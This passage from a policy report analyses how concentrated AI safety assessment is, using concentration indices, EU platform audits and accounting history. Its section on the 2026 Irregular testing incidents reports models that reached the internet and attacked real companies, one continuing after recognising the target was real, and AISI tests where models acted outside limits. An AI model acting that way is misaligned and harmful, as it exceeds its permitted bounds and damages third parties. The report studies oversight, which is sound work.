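Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of signatories, here 2.9. Signing authority is as concentrated among the four organisations as it would be among 2.9 organisations with equal shares. This figure is better for the public, since few people know what an HHI of 3,450 means.

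If one investor controls both B and C, the calculation should treat them as a single signatory with 40%. This raises the HHI to 50² + 40² + 10² = 4,200 and lowers the effective number to 2.4. Combining two firms always raises the HHI by twice the product of their shares, in this case 2 × 25 × 15 = 750. The top-firm share stays at 50%, so it would not show the change. Counting the names on reports would not show it either, because B and C may go on signing under their old names.

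### What the shares leave out

An overall figure can hide a monopoly in one subject. If four of the 20 reports deal with biological weapons and B signed all four, the HHI for biology is 10,000, whatever it is for the whole field. A relying party who cares about biology then has only one signatory to rely on. Brundage and colleagues divide the risks an audit should cover into misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI, and it makes sense to calculate the index for each.

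Another useful measure is the fewest signatories whose failure would void more than half of all reports. Cryptocurrency researchers use a similar count, the Nakamoto coefficient, for the fewest parties that could together take control of a network. In the example the number is two, because A's ten reports are exactly half of the total. One more report from A would give it 11 of 21 and lower the number to one, so it helps to check whether a small change in the reports would change the result.

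The exit measure counts the auditees that would lose their only assessor if a given signatory stopped work. It depends on who assesses whom, so it can't be calculated from shares alone. Suppose three developers use only A, one small developer uses only D, and every developer that hires B or C also has a second assessor. A's exit would leave three developers without an assessor, D's would leave one, and B's would leave none, although B signs more than twice as many reports as D.

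Accounting had a sudden exit of this kind in May 2024, when the SEC barred BF Borgers, a Colorado audit firm, from auditing listed companies. The SEC found that the firm had copied working papers from earlier audits and changed the dates, among other failures. More than 1,500 filings by 369 clients had relied on its work between January 2021 and June 2023, and at least three quarters of those filings did not meet the required standards. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and accepted an immediate, permanent ban.

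A listed company normally has one signing auditor, so all of BF Borgers' current clients lost theirs on the same day. Their quarterly reports were due less than two weeks later, and each report needed a new accountant's review. Companies did not automatically have to withdraw their old filings, but whenever a later filing had to include accounts that BF Borgers had audited, another auditor had to audit them again.

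The HHI would have given almost no warning. If BF Borgers had held all 369 clients at once in a market of 6,000 companies, its share would have been about 6%, adding only 38 points to the index. Its clients could turn to hundreds of other registered firms, but an AI developer that lost its assessor would have only a handful of candidates, some already busy with its rivals. The new assessor would also have to learn the developer's systems before signing anything.

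The last measure applies when a report needs a certain number of signatures to pass, say k out of n. It is how often a signatory's signature is decisive, meaning that the report would pass with it and fail without it. Suppose three careful signatories, A, B and C, each pass 20% of faulty systems, and their errors are independent. If one signature is enough, A's is decisive for a faulty system whenever B and C both refuse, which happens 64% of the time. If the rule requires two signatures, A's is decisive 32% of the time, and if it requires all three, 4%. A careless signatory therefore does the most damage when one signature is enough.

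Under common control, an assessor's share of the work can greatly overstate its signing authority. Suppose three assessors, A, B and C, do equal amounts of work, two of their three signatures are needed, and one owner directs both B and C. Counting B and C as one raises the HHI from 3,333 to 5,556, but that calculation still gives A a third of the authority. A actually has none, because the owner can supply or withhold two signatures and so decides the outcome whatever A's opinion is.

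A rule can also make one signatory indispensable. If at least two of three assessors must sign, including S, the only accredited biosecurity assessor, then an audit can pass with signatures from S and A, S and B, or all three. S could block any of these combinations by refusing to sign, while A could block only the first and B only the second. The Banzhaf index, a measure from the study of voting, is each signatory's share of those five opportunities to block. S has 60% of the power and the others have 20% each, even if S does the least work.

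### The seven disclosed pairs

By mid-November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed three assessors and OpenAI four, which makes seven developer-assessor pairs. METR holds two of them and five other organisations hold one each. The HHI is 1,837 and the effective number of assessors is 5.4. At least three assessors would have to fail before more than half of the pairs were void, and if any one assessor withdrew, both developers would still have others.

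These figures make the field look fairly well spread, but they depend heavily on what counts as a pair.

| What is counted | Pairs | METR's share | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs disclosed by mid-November | 7 | 29% | 1,837 | 5.4 |
| The same, without Goodfire | 6 | 33% | 2,222 | 4.5 |
| The seven, plus Redwood's finished work on OpenAI's monitoring | 8 | 25% | 1,563 | 6.4 |
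| The seven, plus METR's finished risk report on Google and Meta | 9 | 44% | 2,593 | 3.9 |
| Only access described as employee-like | 1 | 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

Goodfire could arguably be left out, since its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. There is also a case for counting finished work, because people keep relying on a report after the assessor has completed it. The Google and Meta row also changes the exit measure. METR is the only non-governmental outside organisation that the public record connects with a recent assessment of either company's internal models, so its withdrawal would leave both companies without such an assessor.

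METR is alone in the last row because Anthropic describes only METR's access as employee-like, and OpenAI's assessors have less access. This could change soon. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators in general will have access comparable to an employee's, and it presents the Accenture partnership as a step towards embedding them. In its October announcement, Anthropic gave Faculty less access for the time being. If Faculty reached METR's level, the HHI in that row would halve to 5,000.

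Concentration looks worse when the engagements are sorted by risk than it does overall. On one reasonable sorting, METR's two engagements and those of Apollo, Transluce, Goodfire and Faculty all deal at least partly with unintended behaviour, which gives an HHI of 2,222. SecureBio and Faculty cover misuse, for an HHI of 5,000, but only SecureBio reviews chemical and biological weapons. None of the seven announcements describes an assessor whose main task was to check information security or social effects. The HHI cannot be calculated for a subject with no signatory, so a table that lists only indices would omit these two subjects, which are the worst cases.

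OpenAI's four assessors do such different tasks that their work barely overlaps. This division of labour is sensible, but it gives each assessor a small monopoly, in the sense that a reader who wants a second opinion on Apollo's findings, for example, will not get one from the other three.

Anthropic writes in the Accenture announcement that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, and neither company appears to formally need an assessor's approval before it releases a model.

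Seven pairs are too few to support much of a conclusion. Even if every pair had a different assessor, the HHI would be 1,429, so METR's second contract adds only 408 to reach 1,837. Of the 21 ways to choose two of the seven pairs, only one gives two pairs with the same assessor. A single new contract would also change the index substantially. It would rise to 2,188 if Google hired METR and fall to 1,563 if Google hired a new assessor.

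A pair count also gives equal weight to very different amounts of work, such as the 24 person-months in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the six-week pilot in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Published announcements still showed seven pairs in early December, but the number should soon grow. Anthropic was in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the six signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety.

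Four of those six companies have not published a pair, and the field's concentration in 2027 depends almost entirely on whom they hire. If all four hired METR, it would hold six of 11 pairs and the HHI would rise to 3,388. If they all hired the same large accounting firm, the HHI would be 2,066. If they hired four different newcomers, it would fall to 1,074, with an effective number of 9.3.

### A larger case: the Digital Services Act audits

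Europe's audits of very large online platforms offer more reports to count. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires an outside audit of any platform with more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026). Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* says that the first 19 services published their reports in November and December 2024. The second round covered 23 services, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Both firms conduct these audits, so the public depends partly on the auditors for statistics about their own market.

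The data are clearest for social media. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists the first-round auditors of eight platforms. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, Deloitte audited LinkedIn, and FTI Consulting audited X.

For the other services, we can calculate limits. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* reports that only two smaller firms took part in the first round, FTI for X and Holistic AI for Wikipedia, so EY, KPMG and Deloitte must have shared the remaining 17 audits. Deloitte audited the fashion retailer Zalando, which leaves nine services that could have gone to any of the three. The lowest HHI in the table comes from spreading those nine as evenly as possible, and the highest comes from giving them all to EY.

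The second round is harder to measure. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) found that only two of the 19 original services, X and AliExpress, had changed auditor. The ranges for 2025 allow for any replacement auditor at those two and any auditor at the four new services.

| Round and services | EY | KPMG | Deloitte | Others | HHI | Effective number | Fewest whose failure voids over half |
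|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, eight social platforms | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4,375 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 2024, all 19 services | 5–14 | 1–10 | 2–11 | 2 | 2,742–5,623 | 1.8–3.6 | 1–2 |
| 2025, the same eight platforms | 5–6 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 0–1 | 4,375–5,938 | 1.7–2.3 | 1 |
| 2025, all 23 services | 5–19 | 1–15 | 2–16 | 1–7 | 1,758–6,938 | 1.4–5.7 | 1–3 |

Even the lowest figure for 2024 is well above the figure for the seven AI pairs, and the comparison is fairer than it looks, because 19 reports could have produced an index as low as 526. Among the social platforms, EY's failure alone would have voided more than half of the audits. The range for all 23 services is too wide to show whether concentration rose or fell in the second year. Someone could find out in an afternoon by opening each platform's report and recording who signed it, which is roughly what a public register would do.

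The choice of unit affects the HHI here too. Meta owns both Facebook and Instagram, so the eight social platforms belong to seven companies. Counting companies instead of platforms lowers the first-round HHI from 4,375 to 3,878.

Each service has one auditor, so if EY had left, at least five social platforms would have needed a new one. Some of the other firms might have been ineligible, because the act bars an auditor that has sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, and Tech Policy Press notes that many of the platforms already had relationships with the three big firms. A platform that had recently bought such services from both KPMG and Deloitte, for example, could not have hired either as its auditor.

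It is also debatable whether EY, KPMG and Deloitte should count as three separate signatories. FTI's report on X was relatively critical and included negative opinions on subjects that the European Commission was already investigating. The DSA Observatory says this broke with a norm that the three firms were trying to establish through an industry coalition. If they agree on how to handle the hardest questions, a reader gets fewer separate opinions on those questions than there are signatures. Treating them as one signatory would raise the first-round HHI to 8,061 and lower the effective number to 1.2. That would go too far for most purposes, since different people at different companies did the work, but it gives an upper limit on how much a shared approach could matter.

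### Why merger law does not supply a threshold

The 2023 US merger guidelines offer one possible threshold for when an HHI is too high. They classify a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, and presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. The seven AI pairs are just above that threshold. Under the 2010 guidelines, which set it at 2,500, the same pairs would have been only moderately concentrated, and nothing about AI assessment explains the difference.

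The thresholds were also designed for a different purpose, which is to help judge whether a merger will leave customers paying more or getting a worse product because firms no longer have to compete for them. An AI assessor's customer is the developer, which may welcome a lenient report. The people who need protection are relying parties, who mostly pay nothing and have no say in which assessor is chosen. More competition could help the developer find a more lenient assessor, so a low HHI is not necessarily good for relying parties, nor a high one bad.

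Merger cases usually rely on shares of revenue, which make little sense where some assessors charge no fee. METR, for example, would have a share of zero. Measuring by spending would probably put Accenture first, even though METR has deeper access to Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation, far more than METR's donors have committed.

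The HHI also works poorly when there are few developers. If five developers each hired a different assessor, the HHI would be 2,000, which counts as highly concentrated even though the field would be as spread out as possible. With six developers, the lowest possible value is 1,667, and it would rise above the 1,800 threshold if just two of them shared an assessor.

The guidelines are still useful for noticing changes. If one owner acquired two assessors, the 750-point rise in the invented case would be a good reason to look closely at who controls whom. Whether the acquisition was harmful would depend on things the index doesn't measure, such as whether the two assessors had been checking each other's work.

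### What a public register would need

Most of the uncertainty in these calculations comes from missing records. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund analysis of the quantity and quality of audits and auditors, and to publish the results. A register of engagements would be the obvious place to start, and the table lists what it should hold.

| Field | Why a reader needs it |
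|---|---|
| Signatory, named lead and ultimate owner | To calculate shares by controller and notice common ownership |
| Subcontractors, shared test sets and AI models used in the analysis | To find assessors that could all miss the same fault |
| Developer, model version, and start and end dates | To count developers and models, and to see when a report has gone stale |
| Risk area and type of statement | To calculate concentration within each subject and reveal subjects that nobody covers |
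| Staff, time, access and exclusions | To weight a four-month audit more heavily than a short review |
| Who chose the assessor, who paid, how much, and any free services | To see dependence that shares of reports do not show |
| Other business, past joint work, shareholdings and donors' stakes | To judge independence, and to work out who could replace whom |
| Control over publication, redactions, and work that ended without a report | To detect opinion shopping |
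| Number of users, and any law, contract or insurance policy that relies on the report | To weight reports by what depends on them |
| How many signatures the rule requires, and whose | To find out which signature is decisive |
| Corrections, withdrawals and faults that came to light later | To build up a record for each signatory |

Some of this information is already public but scattered, and the AI Evaluator Forum asked for more of it in its letter. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work. Apollo also lists its earlier joint research with OpenAI, including stress tests of training methods meant to stop models from scheming. That experience makes Apollo better at the job, but it also means Apollo may now have to judge the results of methods it helped OpenAI examine. A reader of the final report should be able to learn this without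 searching old blog posts.

Commercial products should have their own entry. Apollo's website promotes a monitoring product called Watcher, and Transluce offers Docent, a tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. A reader would want to know whether OpenAI pays for either, although selling software to the public is not in itself a conflict of interest.

The entry for work that ended without a report will meet the most resistance. A developer could reasonably object that a cancelled contract might look like a hidden scandal when the assessor had only run out of staff. To address this, a register could require an entry when the engagement begins, before anyone knows the result, and let both sides give a reason if it stops early. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same purpose.

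New laws will provide only some of the data for the table. The audit reports published in Illinois will be enough to calculate shares and exits for the companies the law covers. In California, readers will be able to look up who is allowed to sign, but not who signed for which company.

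## What concentration does to audit quality

A register could show that two or three organisations sign most AI safety reports, but not whether this makes the reports worse. Critics of concentration expect that a few dominant assessors will miss the same faults, and that one assessor's mistake will affect many developers at once. They also doubt that anyone will punish a firm that has no replacement, and worry that a single school of thought will decide what counts as a good test. Defenders reply that a large assessor has more to lose from a scandal, and that more competitors give a developer more chances to find a lenient one.

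### Three assessors with one blind spot

Suppose three assessors examine the same model, and each has a 30% chance of missing a serious fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

Now suppose that 10% of faults lie in a blind spot that all three assessors share, perhaps because they use the same test questions. Each assessor still misses 30% of faults overall, so each must miss 22.2% of those outside the blind spot (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222 = 0.3). The chance that all three miss a fault is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222³, or 11%, about four times as high as before. Nobody could detect the difference from one assessor's record, because each assessor's overall miss rate is unchanged.

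| Number of assessors | All miss, independent errors | All miss, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 10.2% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 10.0% |

With the shared blind spot, the figure never falls below 10%, however many assessors sign, so a fourth assessor of the same kind barely helps. One whose errors were independent of the other three's would cut the figure from 11% to 5.5%, even if it missed half of all faults.

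The 10% is invented, and the true figure for AI assessors is unknown. But evidence from software suggests that it is hard to make errors independent. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students separately write programs to the same specification, then ran each program on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Similarly, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two assessors could therefore use different models as graders and still overlook the same fault.

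AI assessors also develop their methods together. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of OpenAI's four assessors, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. One co-author, Conrad Stosz, chairs the forum that wrote AEF-1. The paper notes that a listed author need not agree with every claim. In a field this small, assessors could hardly avoid writing standards together, and common standards make reports easier to compare. But if the standards omit an important test, every assessor that follows them may omit it too.

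### Four developers and one contractor

In 2026 a single contractor's mistake affected four leading developers. Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv, tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) reports that Irregular raised $80 million in 2025 and has said it earns millions of dollars a year. Its tests include "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic and OpenAI say their models were told they had no internet access. But the test machines were online, and some models attacked real companies.

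Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how it found the problem. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data.
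- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour.
- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular told the company two days later that its models had also reached the internet and exploited a real website. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Meta announced a similar breach on 5 August. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) explains that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two.

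| Party | What it says went wrong | How it says it found out |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | It left internet access open by mistake, and a fictional company's name matched a real domain | Its own review, and work with a client |
| Anthropic | A "misunderstanding" with Irregular; neither side knew that the machines were online | Its own review of test records |
| OpenAI | A misconfigured testing environment and a matching name | Irregular told it |
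| Meta | "A misconfiguration by Irregular" | Irregular told it |
| Google | Gemini guessed logins for sites it believed were part of the exercise | Says it detected the incidents in July |

Google's explanation comes from The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*, which adds that Google does not regard the incidents as misalignment. Irregular's comes from its own *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August. The parties agree that the basic cause was models reaching the internet when they should not have been able to, but they differ on whether to call it Irregular's error or a misunderstanding. Sabin quotes an unnamed source who supports calling it a misunderstanding, saying that the developers and Irregular were not fully aligned on test procedures and safeguards.

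Irregular's and Anthropic's accounts also conflict on how many test scenarios were involved. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario and says the disclosures are not materially separate incidents, but Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Both could be partly right if the matching name affected one scenario and the open connection affected several. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objects that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

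The shared cause is more worrying for a relying party. Four rivals had hired the same contractor, so their tests were not four separate checks. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic added a fourth case, which dated from January. If that date is right, Anthropic's July review missed the earliest known breach, which went unnoticed for more than six months. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which would make them hard to spot in the records. The open connection should have been much easier to find. Anthropic concedes that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped.

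Time pressure may have contributed to the error. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests, and EconoTimes reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, cited time pressure when he discussed the error in November.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the episode is more about managing a supplier than about four developers losing control of their models. That seems right about the open connection, but the models' behaviour also mattered. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real and kept attacking. Irregular discussed the same incident and concluded that it revealed nothing particularly notable about any specific model's capabilities or behaviour. The assessor's public account was therefore more favourable to the client's model than the client's own account. Irregular's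 reason was that most frontier models would have found the site easy to exploit, but that doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it recognised that the company was real.

The public also depended on Irregular to learn how many developers were affected. In August, The Record asked whether there were other clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and Irregular declined to give details. Irregular's own account that month said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google confirmed weeks later that it was also affected, although Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July. A contractor owes its clients confidentiality, but readers in August had good reason to think only three developers were affected.

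This casts doubt on the stated test conditions, since a model that was supposed to be offline may have had help from the internet. It doesn't show that Irregular overlooked a dangerous ability or went easy on a client. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* sensibly suggests that evaluators keep records that let them tell a client, months later, whether its tests used a faulty configuration.

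Using another assessor would not necessarily have avoided the danger. In late July AISI ran a test with internet access deliberately switched on, and models from OpenAI and another developer acted outside the test's limits 19 times. AISI had not told the models how they could use the internet. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days into the test, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI and Irregular both failed to keep models within bounds, but AISI had monitoring that caught the problem quickly.

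Irregular is not in any of the seven developer-assessor pairs that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed by mid-November, so a concentration index based on those pairs would omit it. Readers need to know who supplies the test environment as well as who signs the report.

### What Arthur Andersen's collapse changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both said they looked forward to working with Irregular again. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic will now make outside partners meet certain requirements before they test unreleased models without safeguards. The two developers may be satisfied with the repairs, or they may have few alternatives, but their statements don't show which. Financial regulators have faced a similar problem since the loss of one of the five largest accounting firms.

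In March 2002 American prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen with obstructing justice by destroying documents about Enron. Many clients left, a jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing listed companies at the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but little of the firm remained by then.

Mergers had already reduced the "Big Eight" accounting firms to five, and Andersen's collapse left four. The General Accounting Office's *Public Accounting Firms: Mandated Study on Consolidation and Competition* (2003) found that the Big Four audited 78% of American listed companies, which accounted for 99% of listed companies' sales. Most of Andersen's clients moved to the remaining four, but a large company now had only three alternatives to its current auditor, and often fewer because of the independence rules.

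Arthur Andersen's exit may not have improved average audit quality much. *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (Eisenberg and Macey, 2004) found no significant difference in restatements between large companies audited by Andersen and those audited by the other big firms.

Later cases are consistent with Scholl's claim that governments became reluctant to destroy a large accounting firm. In 2005 KPMG admitted helping wealthy clients evade tax, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case in return for $456 million and outside monitoring. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million, partly because its staff had used stolen information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG kept its right to audit listed companies. In 2024 the SEC permanently banned BF Borgers, which was much easier to replace.

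The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. BF Borgers' failures affected many hundreds of filings, while the 2005 case against KPMG concerned tax advice. Prosecutors were also starting to make similar agreements with large companies in other industries, where a shortage of auditors was not the reason.

A regulator can still act against a large firm, as Japan's did in 2006 when it suspended ChuoAoyama, the local affiliate of PricewaterhouseCoopers, for two months over a fraud at the cosmetics company Kanebo. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) found that about a quarter of the firm's clients left, in a country where auditors faced little risk of lawsuits. Those clients could move to other large firms. If a regulator wanted to suspend the only AI assessor qualified to test for biological risks, it would first have to decide whether no assessment was better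 than a doubtful one.

### Why a large auditor might be stricter

Linda DeAngelo made the best-known argument for large auditors in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981). She defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounts and report it, and her argument mainly concerns the reporting.

An auditor that already knows a client's systems can work more cheaply than a newcomer, and switching would cost the client money. The auditor can therefore expect future profits from the relationship. If it ignores a fault to keep one client, it risks its profits from all the others.

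Suppose each client is worth $1 million in future profits, and one threatens to leave over an adverse report. The auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that people would discover its leniency, in which case it would lose all its other clients. With four clients, leniency saves $1 million and has an expected cost of 5% of $3 million, or $150,000. With 100 clients, the expected cost is $4.95 million. The adverse report is the more profitable choice only if the auditor has more than 21 clients.

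No assessor could have 21 frontier developers as clients. If one served all six companies that signed the White House accord, it would have five other clients to lose, so honesty would be more profitable only if the chance of a bad report being discovered exceeded 20%. An accounting firm with thousands of other clients has more to lose, but only if those clients would leave over a bad AI report. Developers might not leave either, because some of them may prefer a lenient assessor.

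Andersen does not fit the theory well. It audited more than 2,000 listed companies and still approved Enron's accounts. Enron mattered far more to the Houston partners than to the firm as a whole, so the firm's interest in its reputation did not determine their decisions.

The general evidence is mixed. *Can Big 4 versus Non-Big 4 Differences in Audit-Quality Proxies Be Attributed to Client Characteristics?* (Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang, 2011) found that most of the big firms' apparent advantage disappeared in comparisons of similar clients. *Do Client Characteristics Really Drive the Big N Audit Quality Effect?* (DeFond, Erkens and Zhang, 2017) found that the advantage usually remained across many different ways of matching clients.

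Local office size may also matter. In *Big 4 Office Size and Audit Quality* (2009), Francis and Yu studied 6,568 annual audits from 285 American offices of the Big Four. Larger offices issued more going-concern warnings, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. This agrees with DeAngelo's argument, but auditors in larger offices also have more experienced colleagues to consult, so the benefit could come from greater skill.

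### What happened where competition increased

If developers choose their assessors, a new competitor may attract business by being more lenient. Vehicle emissions tests in New York State offer evidence from a similar market, since car owners choose which private garage tests their car. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) used records of 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

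Competition was not assigned at random, so cars in areas with many garages may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. But drivers' behaviour supports the researchers' explanation. In an earlier study of Californian inspections, *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2002), Hubbard found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

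Evidence from bond ratings supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Moody's and S&P dominated the market until a third agency, Fitch, began expanding in the late 1990s. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch gained more business with those where it gained less. Where Fitch's share grew more, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded and worse at predicting default.

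*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) disputes this. It argues that Fitch's share was higher in industries whose ratings would have been higher anyway, and finds no ratings inflation after controlling for these industry differences. The effect of Fitch's growth therefore remains uncertain.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) studied the complicated loan packages sold before the 2008 crash and found that those with the top grade from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with a top grade from only one. An agency also tended to adjust its ratings upwards when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. The second rating gave investors little protection because each agency was responding to the other.

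Research on accounting firms disagrees about whether concentration helps or harms:

- *Audit Market Concentration and Auditor Tolerance for Earnings Management* (Boone, Khurana and Raman, 2012) found that auditors in more concentrated American markets seemed to tolerate more manipulation of earnings.
- *Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?* (Newton, Wang and Wilkins, 2013) found the reverse, with more restatements where auditors faced more competition.
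- *Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings?* (Francis, Michas and Seavey, 2013) studied 42 countries. Earnings quality was higher where the Big Four had a larger share of the market between them, but lower where one or two of the four dominated the rest.

The studies disagree partly because they use different signs of poor quality. Restatements are especially ambiguous, because a market with few of them may have good audits or may have auditors who rarely admit mistakes. The 42-country study suggests another reason. A high overall concentration figure could reflect four evenly matched firms or one dominant firm, and these may have opposite effects on audit quality.

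*Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (Newton, Persellin and colleagues, 2016) is closer to the concern about AI developers. It found signs that American companies successfully shopped for clean opinions on their internal controls, mainly where competition among auditors was strong.

### When another signatory helps

In most of these cases, the company or car owner who wanted a favourable result chose the assessor. Suppose one AI assessor in ten is lenient, and developers know which ones are. A pool of three has a 27% chance of including at least one lenient assessor, and a pool of 20 has an 88% chance. A developer free to choose would find leniency more easily as the pool grew. If somebody else assigned assessors at random, the chance of getting a lenient one would be 10% whatever the size of the pool.

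A newcomer can even improve existing assessors' work if it does not need the auditee's approval. *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (Xia, 2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, began covering that company. Fitch also added competition, but like S&P, it depended on fees from the companies it rated.

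An additional assessor can catch the others' mistakes only if it also examines something they have already examined. The work of OpenAI's four assessors barely overlaps, so most faults have only one chance of being found. Anthropic would probably gain more from a second biosecurity assessor with its own test questions than from another organisation that tests for unintended behaviour. That second assessor should also run its own test environment, or it could repeat the Irregular problem.

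Readers benefit from extra audits only if they can see all the results. If three assessors each independently miss 30% of faults, a faulty model gets three clean reports 2.7% of the time. But if the developer can choose which report to publish, its chance of having a clean one rises from 30% with one assessor to 66% with three.

Even under good rules, adding organisations may not improve assessments while experts are scarce. Brundage and colleagues want the supply of auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality, but ten new firms hiring from the same few teams could leave every team too small. In the earlier example, one well-staffed assessor that missed 11% of faults would do as well as three that each missed 30% and shared a blind spot. The single assessor might be the better use of the available chemists, provided another organisation could take over if it failed.

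## Ways to choose and pay signatories

A developer that hires its own assessor decides who does the work, pays for it, can end the contract, and largely controls who reads the unredacted report. Reformers want to transfer some of those powers to other parties. This can make assessors more independent but still leave the public relying on fewer of them, so each design should be judged on both independence and concentration. Most proposals leave some details open, and the table shows a simple version of each.

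| Design | Who collects the money | Who picks the assessor | Who can dismiss it | Who sees the unredacted report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | The assessor, from the developer | Developer | Developer | Developer and assessor |
| Lottery | Regulator, from developers | Chance, from a list of qualified assessors | Regulator, for bad work | Regulator |
| Common fund | Independent non-profit, from developers | The fund | The fund | Depends on the fund's rules |
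| Insurer pays | Insurer, through premiums | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
| Philanthropy | Assessor, from donors | Assessor, if the developer agrees | Donors can stop grants; the developer can end access | Developer and assessor |
| Public assessor | Government, through taxes or fees | The law | Government | Government |
| Licensed verifier | Verifier, from the developer | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer; government can revoke the licence | Verifier, and government if the law says so |
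| Two signatories | Both assessors, from the auditee | Auditee, in the French version | Auditee, within legal limits | Both assessors |
| Inspector of assessors | Inspector, through a levy | Does not pick | Inspector can remove accreditation | Inspector |

### A lottery, or a regulator's choice

In a lottery, a regulator would list qualified assessors, remove any with ties to the developer, and pick one at random. It would pay the assessor a fixed price from money collected in advance from developers, and would receive the full report. The developer could no longer shop for a lenient assessor, and the assessor would not depend on the developer for its next contract. The Gujarat trial, which combined random assignment with central payment and re-checks, is the best evidence that this combination works. A lottery also spreads the work, because new and well-known assessors on the list have the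 same chance of being picked.

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes to legislators that government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high.

A regulator could instead choose the assessor itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) suggests a pool of auditors whom a public body appoints according to their expertise. This avoids sending a computer security specialist to judge a biology experiment, but a developer can lobby the official who makes the choice. Drawing lots within each speciality would keep most of the benefit of matching expertise and most of the protection against lobbying that random selection gives, as long as each speciality has more than one or two auditors.

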